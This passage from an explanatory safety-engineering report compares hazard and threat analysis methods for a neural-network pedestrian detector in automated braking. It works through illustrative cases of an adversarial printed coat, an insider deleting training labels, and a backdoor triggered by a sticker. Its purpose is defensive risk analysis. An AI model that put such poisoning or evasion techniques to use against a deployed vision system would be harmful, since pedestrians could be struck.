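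Salay, Angus and Czarnecki then applied an FMEA to a classification model in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (2019), with a case study on automated driving. Starting from a finished classifier, analysts can trace a wrong output, such as "pedestrian classified as road", to the vehicle's behaviour. They need another analysis to find where in training the error arose.

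The ML FMEA addresses that question. Its developers, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, work at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They adapted the process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine each step of production. Their version divides machine learning into 11 steps:

1. Request data.
2. Collect data.
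3. Ingest data, which means importing it into storage.
4. Validate data.
5. Preprocess data.
6. Train the model.
7. Tune the model.
8. Analyse the model.
9. Deploy the model.
10. Validate the model.
11. Analyse feedback from its use.

Schmitt and colleagues provide a template with four columns already filled in: the step, the failure mode, the possible causes and the current best practice. The remaining columns are those of an ordinary process FMEA. They include the effect on the larger system or the customer, the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, the resulting RPN, the recommended action and the person responsible.

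One row covers preprocessing, with the guideword "missing" and insufficient data processing as the failure mode. This failure occurs when developers handle missing values poorly, which can bias the model. The recommended practice is a standard procedure for cleaning data.

The template is particularly useful for event A. It includes reminders to collect data on rare situations and to specify conditions such as the season or time of day, so the carmaker could require a certain number of images taken at dusk. It also includes a warning against relying on a single performance measure, because one measure could hide a high miss rate in poor light.

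Some of the recommended practices match their failures less well. For a model that lacks useful features, the template recommends documenting how developers transformed the data. Good records may help someone identify the missing features later, but they don't add those features to the model.

The paper barely covers attacks. It lists security breaches during data ingestion, which can expose sensitive data and cause ethical and legal problems, and proposes encryption, access controls and logs as remedies. Schmitt and colleagues add that these measures keep the training data trustworthy, but they don't trace how an attack that alters data could lead to a car failing to brake. Labelling isn't one of the 11 steps, so event C has no obvious place among them.

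Two of the safety measures would nevertheless help against attackers. The template recommends validating the model on independent data, which could expose event C. It also advises against letting a model keep learning after release, because nobody would have tested what it learned. Following that advice would block attackers who try to corrupt a model through its everyday inputs.

Schmitt and colleagues leave worked examples to a later publication, so their paper doesn't show how well teams can fill in the ratings.

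| | FMVEA | STRIDE-AI | ML FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a row | A component of the operating system | An asset used to build or run the model | A step in the training process |
| Accidental failures | Rows of their own | The team lists them, then maps them to threats | Almost all rows |
| Attacks | Threat modes with a vulnerability and a threat agent | STRIDE threats with known attacks | Security breaches during data ingestion |
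| Physical harm | Columns for the system effect and its severity | A question about harm to users | A column for the effect on the larger system |
| Scoring | Severity × failure or attack probability | Average of the five DREAD scores | Severity × occurrence × detection |

An FMVEA for the braking system can take its list of components from STRIDE-AI and many of its accidental causes from the ML FMEA. FMVEA's own columns then link these components and causes to the harm on the road.

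### Rows for events A, B and C

The scores in the following table are illustrative and don't come from a published analysis. The hacker and the insider come from FMVEA's engine test stand. The scores assume that the carmaker uses a standard, widely available model and that annotators can delete boxes without a second person checking.

| | Event A: dusk | Event B: printed coat | Event C: deleted boxes |
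|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Neural network | Camera and neural network | Labelled training images |
| Cause or vulnerability | Too little light, and too few similar training images | A pattern can change the output even though a person would still see a pedestrian | Nobody checks the annotators' deletions |
| Threat agent | None | Hacker who designs the pattern | Insider at the supplier |
| Failure or threat mode | Partial function: the network draws no box | Tampering with the scene | Tampering with the labels |
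| System status | Driving in poor light | Driving in daylight | Training, before the weights reach the car |
| System effect | The car doesn't brake | The car doesn't brake | The car doesn't brake |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Motivation + capabilities | No score | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Reachability + unusualness | No score | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Attack probability | No score | 7 | 8 |

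Event A needs a failure rate rather than an attack score. Dusk comes every day, so event A may well be the most common of the three. Scoring it as an attack, with the lowest score for every factor, would give it a total of 4 and rank it last because there is no attacker with a motive.

For event C, the system status column needs two entries, because the attacker acts during training and the harm appears on the road.

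### What reachability measures

Event B's score of 7 depends on what "reachability" means. The camera has no network link of its own, so its reachability gets the lowest score, 1. But an attacker only has to walk past the camera in the coat, which anyone can do on a public road. If reachability includes access to the camera's view, it should score 3, which raises the total to 9.

This reverses the order of the two attacks. If "catastrophic" counts as 4, event C has a risk number of 32, while event B has 28 with the narrow meaning and 36 with the broad one. The two points also make a large difference because many combinations of FMVEA scores have similar totals. Of the 81 possible combinations, 15 total less than 7 and 50 total less than 9.

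The reasoning in the 2014 paper supports the higher score. Schmittner and colleagues consider a successful attack relatively improbable if the system has no public network connection and is in a restricted area. The reachability scale covers only the network connection. Leaving out location makes little difference for a test stand inside a plant, but the car's camera is on a public road.

One possible change is to score reachability for every route by which information reaches the component and use the highest score. A camera would score 1 in a locked room, 2 in a factory yard and 3 on a public street. All street cameras would then have the same reachability, so the other factors would have to distinguish them.

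For event C, reachability describes the supplier's labelling system. An analyst who scored the car instead might choose 3, because the car receives its weights over a mobile connection, but the attacker never uses that connection. The labelling system itself would score 3 if annotators worked from home through a public website. Each row should therefore name the system the analyst is scoring.

The other scores have problems too:

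- **Capabilities:** suppose somebody publishes a finished pattern, so that an unskilled imitator only has to print it. The imitator's total is 6 (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) with the narrow meaning of reachability. The hacker's total is still 7, so the highest score for event B stays the same although the attack has become much easier. An analyst could avoid this by judging whether attackers have the skills that this attack requires, instead of judging their general ability.
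- **Unusualness:** if the carmaker designs its own model and keeps it secret, this score falls from 3 to 1 and event B's total falls to 5. But Mauri and Damiani describe attackers who build a near-copy of a model by querying it, so a secret model may deserve more than 1.
- **Detection:** unlike FTMEA and the ML FMEA, FMVEA doesn't score this, so event C would still receive 8 if the carmaker had an independent team collect the test images.

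### An attack that starts in training

A single FMVEA row can name the cause of event C and its final effect, but it leaves out the steps between them. The car industry's FMEA handbook records such steps in linked rows. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the handbook's example of an electric window motor. A small part inside the motor bends, so the wrong coils receive current, and the motor turns too slowly and with too little force. If the analyst examines the whole motor next, the wrongly connected coils become the cause.

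Event C can use the same structure, in which each row's failure mode is the next row's cause:

| Component | Cause | Failure or threat mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | Nobody checks the annotators' deletions | An insider deletes boxes | The network misses similar pedestrians |
| Neural network | An insider deletes boxes | The network misses similar pedestrians | The car doesn't brake |
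| Braking system | The network misses similar pedestrians | The car doesn't brake | The car hits a pedestrian |

The severity in the top row has to come from the bottom row. Otherwise, an analyst might treat the deleted boxes as a minor data problem, much as the engine test stand analysis gave stolen login credentials the lowest severity. STRIDE-AI's network of functions can help a team find these links between rows.

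The analyst has to carry the attack score in the other direction, from the labels down to the braking system, because only the top row has an attacker. In the other two rows, the training software and the braking controller work as their developers intended, so an engineer who read only those rows would mistake event C for an ordinary training error.

Linked rows work when one event leads to the next, but are less suitable when two things have to go wrong together. Event C succeeds only if the attacker deletes enough boxes and testing doesn't reveal the damage. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of deleting enough boxes unnoticed, and the tests then have a 20% chance of missing the result. The attack succeeds in 2% of attempts (0.1 × 0.2). If the same annotator can also delete boxes from the test images, the tests may almost never reveal the damage, and the figure could approach 10%. An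 attack tree can show both conditions and their common cause, but an FMVEA total can't.

A backdoor is even harder to cover in the table because the attacker acts twice. They change some of the labels during training, and later put a trigger, such as a sticker, in front of the car. If these steps are in separate rows, both may look harmless, since the network trained on the changed labels passes every ordinary test and the sticker wouldn't fool an untouched network. Accidents and attacks can combine in the same way. A printed coat that fails to fool the network in daylight might succeed at dusk, but neither the row for event A nor the row for event B includes that case.

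### What would calibrate the scores

For event A, finding a failure rate mostly requires testing. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives an example to follow, because its FMEA ties the ratings to frequencies. The occurrence rating runs from "failure unlikely", below 0.01%, to "failures inevitable", above 5%. The detection rating depends on the probability that a failure goes unnoticed, from below 0.0001 to above 0.2. The ratings still rely on expert knowledge where robust data is missing.

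A team would have to state the conditions for each rate. In the earlier illustration, the network missed 10% of pedestrians in poor light but 1.45% on average. On the medical scale, only the rate for poor light falls in the worst class.

For an attack, the team needs to know how often someone tries and how often an attempt works. FMVEA adds both into one total, since motivation affects mainly the number of attempts, while the other three scores affect mainly their success. Tests can measure success:

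- For event B, testers with a fixed budget could design patterns, print them on coats for a dummy and count how often a car on a test track fails to brake.
- For event C, testers could delete boxes from a copy of the training data, then record how many deletions the supplier notices and how far the miss rate rises after training.

It is much harder to find out how often people attempt an attack. Younus and colleagues note that FMEA is difficult to apply to systems without a failure history. Victims may also keep successful attacks secret. The decoys that Schmittner and colleagues discuss could provide some evidence about event C. For example, a supplier could set up a false labelling project and monitor it for tampering. No similar decoy is possible for a printed coat on a public road.

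Until such data exists, a team can calculate how common an attack would have to be to matter as much as an accident. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the fleet encounters 100,000 pedestrians, 5% of them in poor light, and misses 10% of those in poor light. Event A then accounts for 500 missed pedestrians (100,000 × 0.05 × 0.1).

If the printed coat works in 40% of encounters, 1,250 of the 100,000 pedestrians would have to wear one to cause another 500 misses. That seems unlikely, although an attacker who wants to harm one particular person needs only one coat. If the boxes deleted in event C all belonged to wheelchair users, who make up 1% of the pedestrians, and the new weights miss half of these users, a single successful attack also causes 500 misses (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5). FMVEA's scores of 7 or 9 for event B and 8 for event C don't reflect this difference, because none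 of the four factors measures how many people an attack can reach.

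## Can CHASSIS describe harms from a learned component?

CHASSIS has no scores to adapt for a neural network, so its usefulness depends on whether a team can still use its guidewords and diagrams to find the harm and its causes. Searches of the web and a large preprint server, in several wordings, found no published CHASSIS analysis of a learned component. The closest match in notation is *Safety & Security Alignment in Requirements Engineering Process for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ribeiro and Castro, 2022), a doctoral plan to combine misuse cases with STPA, but its only misuse case diagram is for an online shop.

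The word "misuse" also complicates the search because its scope varies. In acatech's *Artificial Intelligence*, the cryptographer Jörn Müller-Quade applies it to working systems used for malicious purposes, such as an autonomous car used in an attack. A CHASSIS misuse case also covers accidents and attacks that make the system itself go wrong.

Some researchers have instead used STRIDE to look for attacks on machine-learning systems. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* lists three such studies, including Mauri and Damiani's. In another, *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation in Machine Learning Based Systems*, Wilhjelm and Younis (2020) wrote that no systematic process yet existed for finding security requirements that cover both attacks on the model and ordinary attacks. Adam Shostack, however, writes on the Shostack + Friends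 Blog that he wouldn't generally expect STRIDE to lead analysts to attacks that perturb a model's input, unless they had special training.

Two studies have applied HAZOP guidewords to learned components. CHASSIS uses the same kind of guidewords to find harms, so these studies are the best available evidence of how CHASSIS might perform on such components.

### HILLS and the underwater vehicle

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called HILLS and tries it on an underwater vehicle that finds and enters a dock by itself. A camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used object detection network, and the vehicle plans its path from YOLO's output.

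HILLS divides the system into three levels:

| Level | What the team examines | Example of a deviation | Result | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | The user, the hardware and data transmission | No data reaches the classifier from the camera | Hazard: the vehicle strays into an unsafe area | A second guidance system that uses sound |
| ML lifecycle | Mainly data collection, labelling, settings and deployment | Someone gives an image the wrong label | Latent hazard: low prediction accuracy | A check of the labels |
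| Inner ML | The network's layers, grouped by function | The network extracts the wrong features | Latent hazard: wrong outputs | Tools that show which layer contributed most to the error |

A latent hazard can't cause an accident directly, because no hardware is involved at that level. The team works from the top down and can stop once it has dealt with every hazard, so it may never need to examine the network's layers.

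Qi and colleagues redefine some old guidewords. In a chemical plant, "less" could mean too little water, and here it means too little data. "Part of" now refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add five guidewords:

- **Wrong:** a setting or data value is wrong.
- **Invalid:** a value or data flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components.
- **Incomplete:** a data value is incomplete.
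- **Incapable:** nobody can label part of the data.
- **Perturbed:** an external attacker has altered the data.

The threats they found include data poisoning, backdoors and calculated disturbances in the input. Against poisoning, they suggest checking where the data came from.

Event C, in which someone at the supplier deletes boxes from the training images, is hard to place in this scheme. The published rows for labelling list only human mistakes and incomplete data, while poisoning appears under data collection. "Perturbed" doesn't quite apply either, because an annotator isn't an external attacker. A team that followed the definitions closely could consider careless annotators and outside hackers but miss a dishonest annotator.

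The links between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for a causal connection where the same guideword appears at two levels, such as "no action" and "no localisation". They concede that this works only in the ideal case, since experts may choose different words for the same problem. They also treat the higher level as the likely cause, whereas in event C the causal chain runs from the labels up to the car. They sketch a Bayesian network as an alternative, a diagram that connects causes and effects through probabilities, but the probabilities they give are illustrative and they call its practical use an open challenge.

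HILLS gives a team more places to look for harm than a diagram of the finished vehicle does. The case study doesn't measure how many of its findings an ordinary HAZOP would have missed.

### The TIGARS golf cart

The second study is part of the TIGARS project, named after its report, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. Its test vehicle was a modified golf cart intended as a taxi on private property. The cart combined YOLO with a stereo camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles and set its speed.

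The researchers drew a simplified diagram of the cart's architecture and chose three interfaces that involve learned components, including object detection and fusion, which combines data from different sensors. They applied standard guidewords to the flow of data and its values. For each deviation, they considered both accidents and malicious acts as possible causes.

In the published example, the guideword is "no action" and the deviation is that no image arrives from the camera. A hardware failure or someone tampering with the lens could cause this. Either could make the cart stop unnecessarily, which is a hazard if it happens too often. The existing safeguards were a cross-check with the LiDAR and checks before each test. The researchers recommended two more, one to detect a dead camera feed and one to assess image quality.

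They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the system, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale, then study it and practise on it. They concluded that such an attacker could pose a credible threat to the learned components if able to modify their inputs or outputs. The ordinary software was also vulnerable. False data sent to the speed-planning component could make the cart hit an obstacle that its LiDAR had already detected, or brake in the middle of a junction.

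These findings come from a research vehicle whose developers had done only preliminary work on security, so they are weak evidence of how easily someone could attack a production car. The procedure is more useful than the findings. HILLS gives attacks a separate guideword, while TIGARS lists them beside accidents as causes of the same deviation. The TIGARS approach suits CHASSIS better for the braking system, because it may be impossible to tell from a missing box whether someone caused it deliberately.

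### Guidewords for the braking system

A CHASSIS team would begin with normal use. If it drew only the driver and the car, it would have one use case, "brake for a pedestrian". It should add "label street images" and "release new weights", which take place before the drive. The guidewords could then lead to these questions, which are illustrative and don't come from a published analysis:

| Guideword | Use case | Question | Event |
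|---|---|---|---|
| No | Brake for a pedestrian | What if no box arrives for someone in the road? | A, B and C |
| Less | Release new weights | What if developers trained the network on too few images taken at dusk? | A |
| Incapable | Label street images | What if annotators can't tell whether a dark shape is a person? | A |
| Perturbed | Brake for a pedestrian | What if someone has arranged the scene to fool the network? | B |
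| Incomplete | Label street images | What if boxes are missing, by mistake or on purpose? | C |

The fourth question covers event B only if "perturbed" is defined broadly, since the attacker changes a coat and does not alter the data. A team could agree on that broader definition before it starts. The last question should cover dishonest annotators explicitly, because event C fits HILLS so poorly.

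### Three misuse cases

In normal operation, the camera sends a frame to the network, the network sends a list of boxes to the braking controller, and the controller sends a command to the brakes if necessary. The written use case should state that this sequence assumes the network reports every pedestrian.

The misuse case for event A, in which the network misses a pedestrian at dusk, has no obvious misactor. CHASSIS allows a faulty component to be the misactor, but here no component is faulty. The team could still name the network as the misactor and record the poor light as a condition. The camera sends a dark frame, the network returns a list with no box for the pedestrian, the controller sends no command, and the car hits the pedestrian. One requirement could be that the network misses no more than an agreed share of pedestrians in every range of light in which automatic braking is active.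 Another could be that the car tells the driver when it is too dark for automatic braking to work.

**Event B: hide a pedestrian with a printed coat.** The misactor is the person who designs the pattern. The wearer may know nothing about it and is also the likely victim, so the two need separate lines in the sequence diagram. The designer shows patterns to a car of the same model, changes them until the car stops reacting, and gives the wearer the finished coat. The designer is the expert attacker whom the TIGARS researchers assumed. When the wearer crosses the road, the camera sends an accurate frame, the network returns no box, and the car doesn't brake. The carmaker could have its cars report every case in which another sensor detects an obstacle that the network missed. These reports might reveal the designer's experiments, or at least the first near miss.

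**Event C: delete pedestrians from the training images.** The misactor is an annotator at the data supplier, and the sequence is longer:

1. The annotator deletes the boxes around some pedestrians and saves the images.
2. The supplier delivers the images to the carmaker.
3. The carmaker trains the network, and its tests reveal nothing unusual.
4. The carmaker signs the new weights and sends them to its cars.
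5. Each car verifies the signature and installs the weights.
6. A pedestrian crosses the road, the network returns no box, and the car hits them.

The signature is genuine, so it doesn't help. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* advises teams to assume the training data and its provider are compromised, which directs attention to the first three steps. A suitable requirement is for the carmaker to check a random sample of the delivered images for missing boxes.

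This check would also find honest mistakes. Suppose annotators forget a box in 1,000 of 100,000 images, and the attacker deletes boxes from another 1,000. A 2% sample would then contain about 40 images with missing boxes instead of 20, so the carmaker would notice that the labels had become worse, whatever the reason.

### What the diagrams add

The third misuse case puts the annotator, the supplier and the carmaker's testers in the same diagram as the car. Including them makes a team more likely to invite someone from the supplier, who may know that nobody reviews deleted boxes.

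The pedestrian also gets a line, although they don't operate the car and never agreed to rely on it. This raises questions about what they see and expect. A pedestrian at dusk may assume the car has noticed them and keep walking, much as the controller and pilot in the radio workshop each believed their message had got through. A wheelchair user in the workshop might ask how many of the training images show wheelchairs, which would help with both ordinary gaps in the data and event C.

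The sequence diagram also connects an error in the network to an injury. Tehrani and colleagues (2024) describe how a wrong prediction can quickly lead to a collision. They cite Salay and colleagues, who observed that a link is missing between safety requirements for the whole system and performance guarantees for its components. The diagram shows which component needs a guarantee and what happens if the component doesn't meet it, but it can't guarantee the component's performance.

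### What the diagrams leave out

A sequence diagram shows that the network gave a wrong answer, but not why. The last messages are the same in all three events: the network receives a frame, it sends a list without the pedestrian's box, and the controller does nothing. In the radio workshop, the diagram contained the whole explanation, because two people had pressed their buttons at the same moment. The explanation for a missed pedestrian is in the network's weights, and no message shows how they turned the image into a list without that box.

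Adding the training process helps only partly. The diagram for event C includes the deleted boxes, but it reduces training to a single arrow, so it can't show how many deletions it takes to make the network miss someone. HILLS goes further and covers the network's layers, but its published examples concern design choices, such as using more layers or a lower learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the weights). Such advice may improve a network without explaining why it missed one person in a dark street.

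A diagram also describes a single course of events, so it doesn't show how often a network fails. The network may miss a pedestrian in three frames and detect them in the fourth, still in time to brake. The team therefore needs test results to fill in the "agreed share" in the requirement for event A.

Donald Firesmith raised an older objection to misuse cases. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of ways to diagram attacks, reports his view that misuse cases are good for analysing threats but unsuitable for specifying security requirements, because they concentrate on how an attacker succeeds. He proposed security use cases, which describe how the system achieves its goals. For the braking system, the team could turn the three misuse cases into one security use case, "confirm that the road is clear".

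### One requirement for accidents and attacks

This use case leads to a requirement that serves both safety and security: "The controller may treat the road as clear only if the camera and the radar both report that it is clear." The radar can help in events A and B, and in event C if its software didn't learn from the same labels.

The wording needs care, because a rule that both sensors must agree before the car brakes would have the opposite effect. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the camera's network misses 10% of pedestrians at dusk, the radar misses 5%, and their errors are independent:

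| | Brake if either sensor reports a person | Brake only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians at dusk | 0.5% (0.1 × 0.05) | 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) |
| Missed pedestrians in a coat that always fools the network | 5% | 100% |

The safer rule causes more unnecessary braking, because a false alarm from either sensor can trigger the brakes. Chockalingam and colleagues include discussion of such trade-offs in the steps of CHASSIS. A team might decide that the car should slow gently and warn the driver when the sensors disagree, and brake hard only if the disagreement lasts.

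In the TIGARS tests, the golf cart's software sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single brake signal then brought the cart to a complete stop. The researchers proposed reacting only after several consecutive signals, but this would delay braking. At 30 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels almost another metre during two extra frames.

The same tests are a reason to check whether the second sensor works where the first one fails. The cart's LiDAR was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but in the laboratory it missed one or measured its distance inaccurately. The problem hadn't appeared in the simulator.

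The sensors can also lose their independence during development. Engineers may save money by training the radar's software with labels copied from the camera images. The boxes deleted in event C would then be missing from both sensors' training data, and both sensors could report that the road was clear. The requirement should therefore prohibit the sensors from sharing training labels, and the team should recheck this after each update. University of York guidance similarly recommends reviewing the hazard analysis whenever a safety-related component changes.
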